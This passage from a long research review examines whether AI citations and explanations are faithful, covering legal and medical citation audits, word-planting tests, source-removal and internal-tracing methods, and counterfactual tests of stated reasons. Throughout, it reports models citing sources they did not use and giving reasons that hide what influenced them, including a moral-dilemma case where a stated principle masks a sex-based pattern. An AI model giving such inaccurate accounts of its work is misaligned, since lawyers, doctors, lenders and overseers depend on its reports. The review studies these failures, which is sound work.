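With retrieval, the linked documents nearly always exist, but a document's similarity to the question is a poor guide to its legal authority. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned a real case by another judge. They suspect that the search retrieved this case because the short order uses the word "judge" nine times and the plaintiff's name was William Luther. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal law, the same tool relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated concept.

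The money-laundering system filters out superseded policies by date, but case law is harder to filter this way. A later court may overrule a case on one point and leave the rest intact, and a ruling that binds courts in one state may carry little weight in another. Westlaw marks a case with a red flag when it is no longer good law on at least one point. Magesh and colleagues never saw Westlaw's tool cite a flagged case, but it sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without any citation. They suspect that the software generates the text first and then suppresses flagged citations, which would remove the link a lawyer needs to discover the problem.

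An LLM can be given the right document and still misread it. The researchers inferred what had gone wrong by comparing each tool's answer with the documents it displayed. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI and 20% of those from Westlaw. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% for Lexis+ AI and 61% for Westlaw. Better search would therefore probably help Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw, although these causes overlap and the companies don't reveal exactly which passages the LLM received.

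### The medical audit

In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) automated the same kind of check with a system called SourceCheckup. They took 400 pages each from the Mayo Clinic's patient information, UpToDate (a reference work for doctors) and r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask doctors medical questions. GPT-4 wrote one question from each page, 1,200 in all. Five systems answered the questions in January 2024 and listed their sources.

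GPT-4 then split the answers into single statements. For example, it turned a sentence about the rate of a disease in men and women into one statement about men and another about women. Software downloaded the cited pages, and GPT-4 compared every statement with every page. A statement counted as supported if at least one page supported it.

| System | Working links | Supported statements | Fully supported answers |
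|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

Web search almost eliminated dead links, but nearly half of the answers still contained an unsupported statement. GPT-4 with search gave no source in over 20% of its answers, which accounts for some of these failures. Among the answers with sources, at least about 68% must have been fully supported. Close to 80% of answers to questions from the Mayo Clinic pages were fully supported, compared with about 30% for questions from Reddit, which were more open-ended and often needed several sources.

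The procedure is lenient in that a page can count as support for a statement even if the system cited it for a different statement. But it is stricter than ALCE because it never combines pages, so the second statement about the tenant's deposit, which needs two passages, would fail. If GPT-4 first split that statement into one about rent and one about repairs, both would pass. The support rate therefore depends partly on how finely GPT-4 divides the answer.

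SourceCheckup measures whether sources support statements, not whether the statements are true. Wu and colleagues chose this measure because doctors can disagree about whether a medical claim is true, while readers can use a source to judge the claim for themselves. However, a statement can count as fully supported even if its source is outdated.

### How reliable are the graders?

The Stanford researchers graded by hand because they considered automated grading unsuitable for questions of legal authority, which limited them to 202 questions. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4 for grading, so they could check more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. To test its judgments, they had three doctors independently judge 284 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority verdict on 88.0% of the pairs, while the doctors agreed with one another on 85.2% on average.

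These two figures are not quite comparable, because a majority verdict reduces the effect of individual doctors' mistakes. GPT-4 agreed with the individual doctors 85%, 88% and 81% of the time, about 85% on average, so it did roughly as well as a fourth doctor would have. It also showed no sign of favouring its own answers, with 89% agreement on 100 pairs from Claude. However, the 284 pairs came from the Mayo Clinic and Reddit questions, so they don't show how well GPT-4 judges the more technical UpToDate material.

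Doctors also reviewed 110 statements by GPT-4 with web search that the grader had marked as unsupported, and agreed with the grader on 105 of them. Like Gupta's second study with human raters, this review left out everything the grader had accepted.

Small grading errors affect the figures for whole answers more than the figures for single statements. GPT-4 with search made about six statements per answer. If a grader wrongly rejected 5% of supported statements at random, about 26% of fully supported six-statement answers would fail (1 − 0.95⁶).

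Partial support causes more disagreement between ALCE's grader and human judges. The grader matched human judgments 85.1% of the time for citation recall but only 77.6% for citation precision, and it cannot detect when a passage supports part of a statement. Suppose the second statement about the deposit also cited a passage G, which allows both deductions. B and C would then count as irrelevant, because neither supports the whole statement alone and G supports it without them, though a tenant checking the answer might still find all three useful.

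How citation precision is defined can change how models rank. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same outputs from seven models with ALCE's measure and with a revised one. Under the revised measure, GPT-3.5 Turbo's precision rose from 39.5% to 72.3%, which moved it from last place to fourth, and Llama 2 7B dropped from first to sixth. Citation recall changed much less, so it seems the safer basis for comparing systems.

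### Newer systems

Both audits cover systems from early 2024. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the medical audit with 2026 models. Newer legal tests use different questions and measures from the Stanford audit.

Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested newer Westlaw and LexisNexis tools that compare the laws of all 50 US states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state may deduct overpaid food stamps from someone's unemployment benefits. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and the LexisNexis tool 64%, while answering "yes" to everything would have scored 50%. These figures measure whether the answers were correct, not whether the cited sources support them. In one example from the paper, Westlaw's tool wrongly answered "yes" to the food stamp question for Alaska and cited real provisions about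 recovering food stamps and collecting child support, neither of which allows the deduction.

The answer key, a survey by lawyers at the US Department of Labor, contained errors. STARA, a research tool that some of the researchers had helped build, initially scored 83%. Of its 181 apparent false positives, 135 turned out to be real provisions that the lawyers had missed, and correcting the key raised its score to 92%. The researchers did not make the same full correction for the commercial tools. Doing so would probably not raise Westlaw's score much, because only 5 of its 47 apparent false positives on three sample topics proved correct. Westlaw's 300-character limit on questions was a further handicap because it forced the researchers to cut most of the context.

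Some of STARA's mistakes came from expired law. It answered that Michigan bases benefits on a worker's average weekly wage, citing a section that is still in the state's code but applies only to benefit years that began before October 2000. The question did not specify whether expired provisions should count.

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, come closer to measuring support. They tested eight research systems, not commercial products, on 317 questions about the EU's data-protection law (GDPR) and a French-language civil code, and checked each claim by entailment. The best system combined OpenAI's GPT-5 with a keyword search. Of its claims about the GDPR, 1.5% lacked support, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one such claim because the answers averaged 17.9 claims each. If unsupported claims occurred at random at that rate,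 about 24% of answers of that length would contain at least one.

Retrieval still made a large difference to GPT-5. When Das and colleagues replaced the keyword search with one based on meaning, the share of GDPR answers with an unsupported claim rose to 36.2%. Their figures for more serious errors are harder to trust. They define contradicted claims as a subset of hallucinated ones, but they report more contradicted claims (6.1%) than hallucinated ones (1.2%) in the best system's answers on the civil code. The two measures may have used different reference texts.

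*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently with newer models. GPT-5.1 hallucinated citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. The paper also describes filings that a federal court reviewed in October 2026. Their author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

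## Citations attached to sources the model did not use

A lawyer who finds the stated rule in a cited case knows that the citation is correct, but not whether the LLM got the rule from that case. The audits of legal and medical tools only compared statements with sources, so they could not detect post-rationalisation, in which the LLM states a rule it learned in training and then picks a matching case.

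Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, illustrate the problem using the question "What is the capital of Germany?" Suppose that one retrieved document names Berlin as the capital and another praises Berlin's nightlife. A model might take its answer from the first document and cite it, or it might already have the answer from training, look for a document that agrees, and cite the same one. The outputs would be identical, and a reader would notice a problem only if the model had matched the word "Berlin" and cited the nightlife document.

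By their definition, a citation is faithful if the cited document was retrieved, supports the claim, and causally influenced it. The causal condition matters when a source changes. A bank that corrects an error in its lending policy will expect every answer citing the policy to change too, but an answer that came from the model's training data will stay the same and may still cite the policy.

Some systems cannot produce faithful citations because they choose the sources after writing the answer. Gao and colleagues, for example, had software attach the best-matching passages to finished ChatGPT answers, so those passages could not have influenced the answers. A model that receives the passages before it writes can use them, but it may still ignore them.

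### The planting test

If a model cites a passage for its content, a few stray words added to a different passage should not affect the citation. Wallat and colleagues built a test on this idea:

1. The model answers a question from several retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a few words from a cited statement to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for it.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in the prompt.
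4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for the same statement.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, give an example from their version of the test. They asked a model who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited a passage from his Wikipedia article that mentions the role. They then added four words from the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger passage was still in the prompt.

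A program that only looks for the names from the answer in the cited passage might accept the new citation, because the cartoon summary now contains "Heath Ledger". A person reading the summary would see a sentence fragment that never mentions the film.

The moved citation suggests that the model chose which source to cite by matching words. It doesn't prove that the answer came from memory, because the model may have taken Ledger's name from the right passage and chosen the citation separately. Either way, the citation doesn't reliably show where the answer came from.

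### What the 57% figure counts

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained specifically to answer from documents with citations. The questions came from NaturalQuestions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia, and the model received five passages for each. The researchers planted words in three kinds of passage:

| Altered passage | Cases | Original wording came back | Altered passage cited | Share |
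|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved for an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Judged relevant by the model, but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The share in the last column excludes cases where the new answer no longer contained the original wording, because the researchers then had no matching statement whose citations they could compare. If those cases count as failures to attract a citation, the share falls from 57% to 39% (273 of 702).

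The paper's abstract states that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness", but this figure is the share of planted fragments that Command R+ cited under the most favourable conditions. The unfaithful share of its ordinary citations could be lower, because real passages rarely end in a fragment of the answer, or higher, because a model can cite the right passage without having used it.

Command R+ also cites three passages per statement on average, so it can cite an altered passage without dropping another citation. In one case, the model correctly answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in the *Rocky* films. After the researchers added his name to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model cited that passage as well as the two it had cited before. The Nixon citation is absurd, but the other two may be faithful.

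To check that the altered passages did not contain the claims, the researchers gave the model only the altered passage and asked again. It reproduced the statement in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with roughly 30% to 40% when given passages it had originally cited. The gap supports their assumption that most altered passages lacked the claim, but they had expected a much higher rate for the original passages. They suggest that the model's wording may be unstable, or that some of the original citations were unfaithful too.

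### Adding a control

Editing a prompt can change a model's output for reasons unrelated to the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract the rate at which the model cites the same passage without them:

attributable rate = P(cites passage | words planted) − P(cites passage | no words planted)

The experiment tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters, on about 500 questions from each of four datasets. Three of these, NaturalQuestions, QAMPARI and HAGRID, use Wikipedia passages, and RAGTruth uses other web text. The model received five passages per question and had to end each sentence with exactly one citation, so a new citation had to replace the old one. The planted fragment was always the sentence's longest run of four consecutive words, measured in characters.

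Khan and Bhuyan also kept the cases where the four-word fragment did not reappear in the new answer. They found that the fragment reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers even with nothing planted, so its reappearance is weak evidence that planting had an effect.

For retrieved passages that the original answer did not cite, the control rate is zero by design. Deleting the planted words restores the original prompt, and the software always chose the model's most probable next token, so the model repeats its original answer without citing the passage. The attributable rates were 14.0% on NaturalQuestions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as about one citation in seven, but the three Wikipedia datasets together give 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight.

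They cannot explain why RAGTruth's rate is so low, since its passages come from different sources and its answers are longer. The NaturalQuestions rate may include cases where the model cited the wrong part of the right article, because all five passages came from the same document for 37% of those questions.

The control matters most for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. If any citation of the altered passage counts, wherever it appears in the answer, the results look alarming until one compares them with the control:

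| Dataset | Cited with words planted | Cited without | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 84.1% | 100% | −15.9 |
| QAMPARI | 78.9% | 100% | −21.1 |
| HAGRID | 82.0% | 100% | −18.0 |
| RAGTruth | 89.6% | 100% | −10.4 |

The control rate is 100% because the researchers chose only passages the answer already cited. Planting words could only lower the rate, so the 79% to 90% in the first column is not evidence of post-rationalisation. Counting only citations on the sentence that supplied the words gives attributable rates of 10.6% to 19.7%, though only RAGTruth has enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues had already restricted their count to the copied statement, so this control does not account for their 55%.

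Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge another interpretation of a moved citation. They told the model to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage contains some of the answer's words after planting, so citing it could count as following instructions. They have not checked by hand how often this interpretation fits. It seems strained in the Ledger example, where a better source was available, but a longer fragment might contain the whole fact.

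*CITECHOICE* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by reformatting 113 passages as bulleted lists without changing the words or their order. It estimated that this raised citation by 6.7 percentage points. The list format may have made the model rely more on those passages, so the extra citations could still be faithful. But they would mislead a reader who takes a citation as a sign of the best evidence, since the evidence had not changed.

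### Why rewarding correct answers did not help

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Their developers had started from the same Qwen model and trained it by reinforcement learning to search for information and answer questions. In this kind of training, the model produces many attempts, a program compares the final answers with a reference, and the training procedure makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. These are the attributable rates for uncited retrieved passages:

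| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The only statistically significant difference from the base model was on RAGTruth, where R-Search's citations were less faithful by 3.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8).

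The likely reason is that the reward did not depend on which source the model cited. The answer "Heath Ledger" earns the same reward whether the model cites his biography or the cartoon. R-Search's training also rewarded steps in the search, but not the link between a sentence and its source.

The study could have missed a moderate improvement. Khan and Bhuyan estimate that they had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven percentage points, half the base model's rate on NaturalQuestions. The confidence interval for Search-R1 on that dataset runs from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 4.2, so the data are compatible with training having nearly halved the rate. On RAGTruth, even eliminating the problem would have lowered the rate by only 2.9 points, although smaller changes are easier to detect there because there are more statements.

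The researchers also switched off the agents' own search so that every model had the same evidence. This makes the comparison fair but puts the agents in an unfamiliar situation, which may be why Search-R1 answered "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model. Its citations might be better when it chooses its own sources. The comparison also can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of any further training on search data.

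Khan and Bhuyan propose adding the planting test to training, with a penalty whenever the citation follows the planted words. They have not tried this. Since they always planted the fragment at the end of a passage, a model might learn to ignore fragments there, so a developer would need to vary the position and test the result with a different method.

### Removing sources in combination

The planting test tracks the citation but doesn't show which sources the answer depends on. Torres and colleagues examined this for money-laundering alerts by deleting cited evidence. *ProvenAI* (2026) removes each retrieved document in turn, whether or not it was cited. In one example with ten retrieved documents, a model correctly answered that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and cited exactly the two documents that the dataset marks as necessary. One of the cited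 documents turned out to have little influence, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or its citations. This is a single case, and the test counts changed citations as influence, so the seven documents did not necessarily affect the answer itself.

Removing one document at a time can also miss a source that matters if another document contains the same answer. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) therefore reruns the model on combinations of sources and looks for two kinds of rule. Let *S* be all the retrieved sources, *R* a group of them, and *M*(*T*) the model's output from a combination *T*. The user chooses a property of the output to investigate, such as "contradicts the clinical evidence".

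- A retention rule holds if *M*(*T*) has the property for every *T* that contains all of *R*.
- An omission rule holds if *M*(*T*) has the property for every *T* that contains none of *R*.

In their example, a medical chatbot with five documents wrongly plays down rehabilitation as a treatment for Long COVID. The search finds that the answer is wrong whenever documents D2 and D4 are both present, regardless of which other documents the prompt includes. Confirming this takes eight runs, because each of the other three documents can be present or absent. No rule links D2 or D4 alone to the wrong answer, so an investigator would know to examine them together.

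With *n* sources there are 2ⁿ combinations, or 1,024 for ten sources. The search starts with the full set of sources and works down to smaller groups. Once a group fails to produce the property, no smaller group within it can satisfy a retention rule, so the software can skip those. Finding all the retention rules for ten sources still took about 500 model calls on average, and the researchers treat ten as the practical limit. That many calls may be acceptable for investigating a disputed decision, but hardly for every alert at a bank.

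Rorseth and colleagues also tested GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 50 questions that were supposed to require two particular documents. The models often gave the right answer with one or both documents missing, despite instructions to reply "N/A" if the sources were insufficient. Some of the supposedly irrelevant documents contained useful facts. For example, the release dates of Beastie Boys songs were enough to answer whether the Beastie Boys or The Shins formed earlier. In other cases the information was absent from the documents, and the models may have learned it from Wikipedia in training.

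This makes the rules useful for checking citations. If the answer survives the removal of every cited source, the model did not need those sources, though it may have used them when they were available. A run without any sources would help show whether the answer came from the model's memory or from duplicate evidence. The researchers' software skips that run and automatically records "N/A", so anyone using it to check citations would have to change it.

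### Tracing the citation inside the model

Planting and removal examine only the model's inputs and outputs. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examines the internal workings of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. Heuss also worked on the original planting study.

One experiment tested the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one. For example, the relevant document might be "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and the prompt would end with "The capital of Uganda is". After writing "Kampala", the model either opens a bracket for a citation or ends the sentence with a full stop. The difference between its scores for these two tokens measures how strongly it favours citing.

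The researchers then copied internal values from one run into the other, one location at a time, and measured how much of the difference each copy restored:

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Here each term is the difference between the bracket and full-stop scores in that run. A score of 0 means the copied values had no effect, and 1 means they fully restored the preference for citing.

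Whether the model cited the document depended largely on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. Copying the values at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other could restore or break the citation, although the question was identical in both runs. The values at the answer were not among the strongest influences, which is surprising if the model cites a document because it found the answer there.

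In one test, strengthening the model components involved in citation by 20% produced over 90% of the missing citations, with almost no effect on the accuracy of the answers. In another test, weakening them by 40% removed nine of 13 unwarranted citations, with a small loss of accuracy. The citation can change while the answer stays the same, which fits the idea that partly separate processes in the model produce them.

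This is not yet proof, because van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces the answer, and the two processes may overlap. The irrelevant documents were random sentences of the same form, so they would normally be about another subject. A stricter test would use a document such as "Uganda borders Kenya", which contains the right name but not the answer. Their main experiments used one small model and one document at a time, and larger models may work differently.

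### Case files contain facts the model has not seen

Most of these experiments use questions about public facts, many of them from Wikipedia, which the models have probably seen in training. A model could not have learned in training that a particular café deposited $86,400 in September, so it has to take the figure from the transaction record or make it up. For facts of this kind, the rates from the planting tests may therefore overstate how often models cite sources they did not use.

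*MemoReason* (2026) compared real facts with invented ones in otherwise similar tasks. Models may be more likely to answer without enough evidence when the facts are real, since they can rely on memory, but the measured difference was not statistically significant. On one set of questions about facts stated in a document, all nine models did worse with invented facts, six of them significantly. Good results on public facts may therefore partly reflect memory, and a bank should not assume that it will get similar results on its own files.

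Case files also contain rules, and models have learned many of these in training. If the bank's policy on structuring differs from common practice, the model's rationale may describe common practice but cite the bank's policy.

Even when a model relies on the file, its reasons may omit what mattered. Forecasting resembles casework in that the model should not already have the outcome. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) removed news articles one at a time from a forecasting model's prompts. In 460 cases the removal changed the forecast by more than five percentage points, but in 107 of them (23%) the written reasoning did not change.

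Matching names may be even less reliable in a case file than on Wikipedia, because most of the café's evidence concerns the same customer and a shared name cannot show which record supports a sentence. The planting test would also need changes. If a tester copied "nine deposits of $9,600" into the note on the past restaurant case, that note would contain the actual figures, so citing it would be at least partly defensible. A fragment such as "in cash between" would be safer because it states no fact. Banks could run this test on invented files before using real ones, but none of these studies did so.

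## Stated reasons tested by changing the facts

Testers can plant a few words in a passage to test why a model cites it. They can make a similar edit to test the reasons a model gives for a decision, and one kind of reason makes it almost obvious what to change. If the model writes "I rejected this option because X is missing", a tester can add X, ask again, and see whether the model still rejects the option.

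Before doing so, the tester should check whether X is really missing. Suppose an LLM recommends refusing a loan because the file contains no proof of income. If the file contains a payslip, the reason is false, and no experiment is needed to show it. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, found that the text contained the supposedly missing fact in about 32% of the rejections that named a specific gap. The rate was almost the same whether the model volunteered the reason or gave it on request. Rastogi doesn't state how many rejections the percentage is based on, and it seems to come from a pilot with only 40 questions.

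The "candidates" in the title are entities such as films and people, not job applicants. They come from 2WikiMultihopQA, a question-answering dataset, and the model has to pick the one that answers a question. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would misread a CV or a loan file.

### An edit with three controls

One question in the study was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama 3.1 8B received short profiles of six films and chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. When asked which film it had ruled out, it named *The Hole in the Wall* and gave the reason that "the profile does not mention the director's death".

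Rastogi's software took a sentence about a director's death from another film's profile, changed the title, and added it to the profile of *The Hole in the Wall*. According to the added sentence, the film "was Rollin's final film, as the director died in 2010". That claim is false, but the model's stated reason had been only that the profile left the fact out. After this change, the model chose *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the added sentence as its reason.

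That switch proves little by itself, because any added sentence might have caused it. One control therefore added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length to the same profile, according to which the film "was the 39th season of the Segunda División de Chile". Two more controls added the same two sentences to *The Subterraneans*, which the model had not mentioned in its answer. The model's choices were:

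| Added sentence | Added to the rejected film | Added to the unmentioned film |
|---|---|---|
| The missing fact | *The Hole in the Wall* | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| Irrelevant | *Nootrukku Nooru* | *Nootrukku Nooru* |

Each run used a fresh prompt that didn't include the model's earlier answer, and the software always picked the model's most probable next token. Rastogi also repeated every original question unedited. The model's choice stayed the same in all 1,264 cases, so random variation cannot explain the switches.

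In this example, the stated reason seems to have affected the answer. Following it also made the answer worse, since *The Hole in the Wall* isn't one of the two films in the question.

### How much the missing fact mattered

The main experiment had three parts. The first used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and gave them four options per question. The second repeated this with three other models, and the third gave the original models six options.

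In the first part, the model switched to the rejected option after receiving the missing fact but not after the irrelevant sentence in 25 cases, and did the reverse in seven. The odds ratio for matched pairs is therefore 25/7, or 3.57, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.54 to 8.26. But the experiment had about 380 pairs, so the missing fact raised the rate of switching by only about five percentage points. For most questions, the model made the same choice whichever sentence Rastogi added.

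These are the odds ratios for all the comparisons. An asterisk marks those that remained significant after a correction for running twelve tests:

| Comparison | Original models, four options | Other models, four options | Original models, six options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, at the rejected option | 3.57* | 1.67 | 2.13 |
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, at the unmentioned option | 2.83 | 3.25 | 4.40* |
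| Missing fact at the rejected option against the unmentioned one | 1.89 | 0.83 | 2.04* |
| Irrelevant sentence at the rejected option against the unmentioned one | 2.11 | 1.22 | 4.00* |

The ratio of 3.57 remains significant when any one of the three models is left out. The result did not replicate with the other three models, where the counts were 10 and 6. Rastogi notes that this part may have had too few cases, and the interval of 0.61 to 4.59 is compatible with no effect or with one as large as the first. These three models also all derive from the Qwen family, so they are less varied than three unrelated models would be.

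A second measurement, the probability the model gives to the edited option, provides some support for the effect. With the original models, the missing fact raised this probability by 3.8 percentage points more than the irrelevant sentence did. The difference was 3.3 points with the two replication models that allowed the measurement.

Rastogi designed the study mainly for the second row of the table. If a model really chooses by the director's date of death, adding that date to any film should make the model more likely to choose it, even if the model never mentioned that film. This effect was significant with six options but not with four, and the six-option result was due only to Mistral 7B.

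The strongest result came from the irrelevant sentence and does not involve the missing fact. With six options, that sentence moved the model to the rejected option alone in 36 cases and to the unmentioned option alone in nine. The rejected option is usually the model's second choice, with an average probability of 14% before any edit, compared with 6% for the unmentioned one, so a small disturbance may be enough to move it into first place. Rastogi tried to test this by comparing only questions where both options started with similar probabilities, but 85 of the 87 usable cases came from one model, and only nine of the 87 were informative.

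A tester who added only the missing fact would wrongly count some of these switches as evidence for the stated reason. A lender that adds a payslip to a file to test the reason "no proof of income" should also test the file with an irrelevant document of the same length in place of the payslip, and compare the results.

Even this control has a weakness, because the added sentences differ in fluency as well as relevance. A statement that a film was a football season is far less natural than one about its director. Among the third of cases where the two sentences were most alike in fluency, the odds ratio fell from 3.57 to 2.00 and was no longer significant. The new fact can also change which answer is correct. If a question asks who died later, a date of 2010 may be a good reason to switch, whatever the model said before. But in the first part, the effect was larger for questions where the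 dates could not change the correct answer. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reasons caused the original decisions.

### A parsing error that would have changed the results

The models answered in ordinary sentences, so a program had to identify the option each had chosen. In the film example, after the irrelevant edit, the model began its answer with option E, *Nootrukku Nooru*, and then explained why it had ruled out option A, but the program recorded A as its choice.

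It made this mistake in 17.1% of the responses where Rastogi could establish the right reading. With the faulty program, six of the twelve comparisons would have been significant instead of four. The corrected version agreed with an independent rule on all 10,038 responses.

Other errors remain because correcting them would have required new runs. The software identified reasons about someone's parents by searching for "son", which also matched "person" and "Johnson", so it misclassified 112 of 127 cases. In 15.7% of all cases, the model only ranked the rejected option lower and did not claim that anything was missing. Without these cases, the result in the third row of the table is no longer significant.

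Huyut also reversed the conclusion of his study of sanctions alerts after he found a bug. The researchers could make both corrections because they compared their automatic scores with the underlying records. A bank that receives only a vendor's summary score cannot do this, so it should ask for the individual responses and have someone read a sample.

### Influences that the explanation omits

Supplying X tests only the reasons a model gives. In the money-laundering example, the café owner's birthplace could affect the recommendation without appearing in the rationale.

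Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that a model's written reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer. In the same year, Atanasova and colleagues developed a test for such omissions. They trained an editor to insert a reason that changed the model's answer, then checked whether the new explanation reflected it. For example, if adding "the applicant is self-employed" turns an approval into a refusal, a faithful explanation should mention self-employment.

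Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) generalized the comparison in *Walk the Talk?*. They define faithfulness by the difference between the concepts an explanation implies were influential and those that actually were, so an explanation is less faithful if it omits an influential concept or cites one that had no influence. The researchers found explanations that hid the influence of social bias, as well as answers to medical questions that misstated which evidence had mattered.

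### Asking the model for the smallest change

Another approach is to ask the model which change would reverse its own decision. The money-laundering system finds its edits this way. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* that models are bad at estimating how large that change must be.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, report more favourable results for large models. They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from about 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, on two tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and judging how one sentence relates logically to another. Each model classified a text, tried to change its own answer by editing the text as little as possible, and then classified the edited version. Kalyvas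 and colleagues count an edit as faithful if the answer changes.

Each doubling in size was associated with a 12-percentage-point increase in this rate. In larger models, a greater share of the edits also fell on words that human annotators had marked as evidence. The edited texts generally stayed close to the originals.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Kalyvas and colleagues compared each edit with the original text, not with the smallest edit that would have changed the model's verdict. A model could keep 90% of a review and still change several words more than necessary. Their flip rate is also a rather generous measure of faithfulness. A model that replaces "wonderful" with "terrible" will probably reverse its verdict, but this doesn't prove "wonderful" was the reason for the original verdict.

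One variant asked the model to identify the reasons for its answer before editing them. The resulting edits looked like better explanations because they were smaller and matched the human annotations better, but they reversed the answer less often, so they were less faithful by this measure. The money-laundering system also bases its edits on the LLM's stated reasons, so it may have the same problem. An investigator who finds an edit sensible should still ask for the result of the re-run.

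### Predicting what the model will do next

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from testing whether they help someone predict the model's decisions in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) use this test rather than hidden cues in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that tests with hidden cues become less informative as models improve, because the cues influence newer models less often.

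Suppose a model predicts heart disease for a patient and gives the patient's age as the reason. An observer who reads this explanation should expect a different answer for a much younger patient with the same symptoms. The study used smaller LLMs as observers. Each received the original case, the model's answer and a second case that differed in at most two characteristics. It then predicted the model's answer to the second case, once with the explanation and once without.

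The researchers then calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation provided:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 75% to 82%, the gain is 0.07/0.25, or 28%. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanations made predictions worse overall.

The test covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most pairs came from real data on subjects such as heart disease, income and employees leaving their jobs, and one set consisted of moral dilemmas. Explanations helped for every model, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, with normalised gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. The second cases were mostly real records, so they were less artificial than profiles with added sentences.

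It is less clear that the models were describing their own decisions. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The original explanations were more useful in all five families, which they interpret as evidence of self-knowledge. But the advantage was small, since the substitutes provided 88% to 95% of the gain across the families. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. Most of the gain seems to come from general knowledge of how a model would decide such a case, which a model from another family can also supply.

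Explanations can also improve predictions on average and still be wrong in a particular file. In the example with 75% and 82%, suppose there are 100 pairs of cases. The explanations might correct 11 of the 25 wrong predictions and turn four of the 75 right ones wrong, leaving 82 right. For those four pairs, the reader would have done better without the explanation, and nothing in the text would show which four they were.

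Mayne and colleagues found many such cases. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five observers predicted the wrong answer after reading them. In one of the moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men, even though the same principle still required continuing straight. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

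Both decisions spared the women, a pattern the stated principle would have hidden from anyone who saw only the first case. The equivalent in a loan file would be a refusal that cites a neutral rule the model ignores for other applicants. In income predictions, however, misleading explanations were more common after a change in education or occupation than after a change in a protected characteristic (race, sex or age). Protected characteristics may still have influenced the answers.

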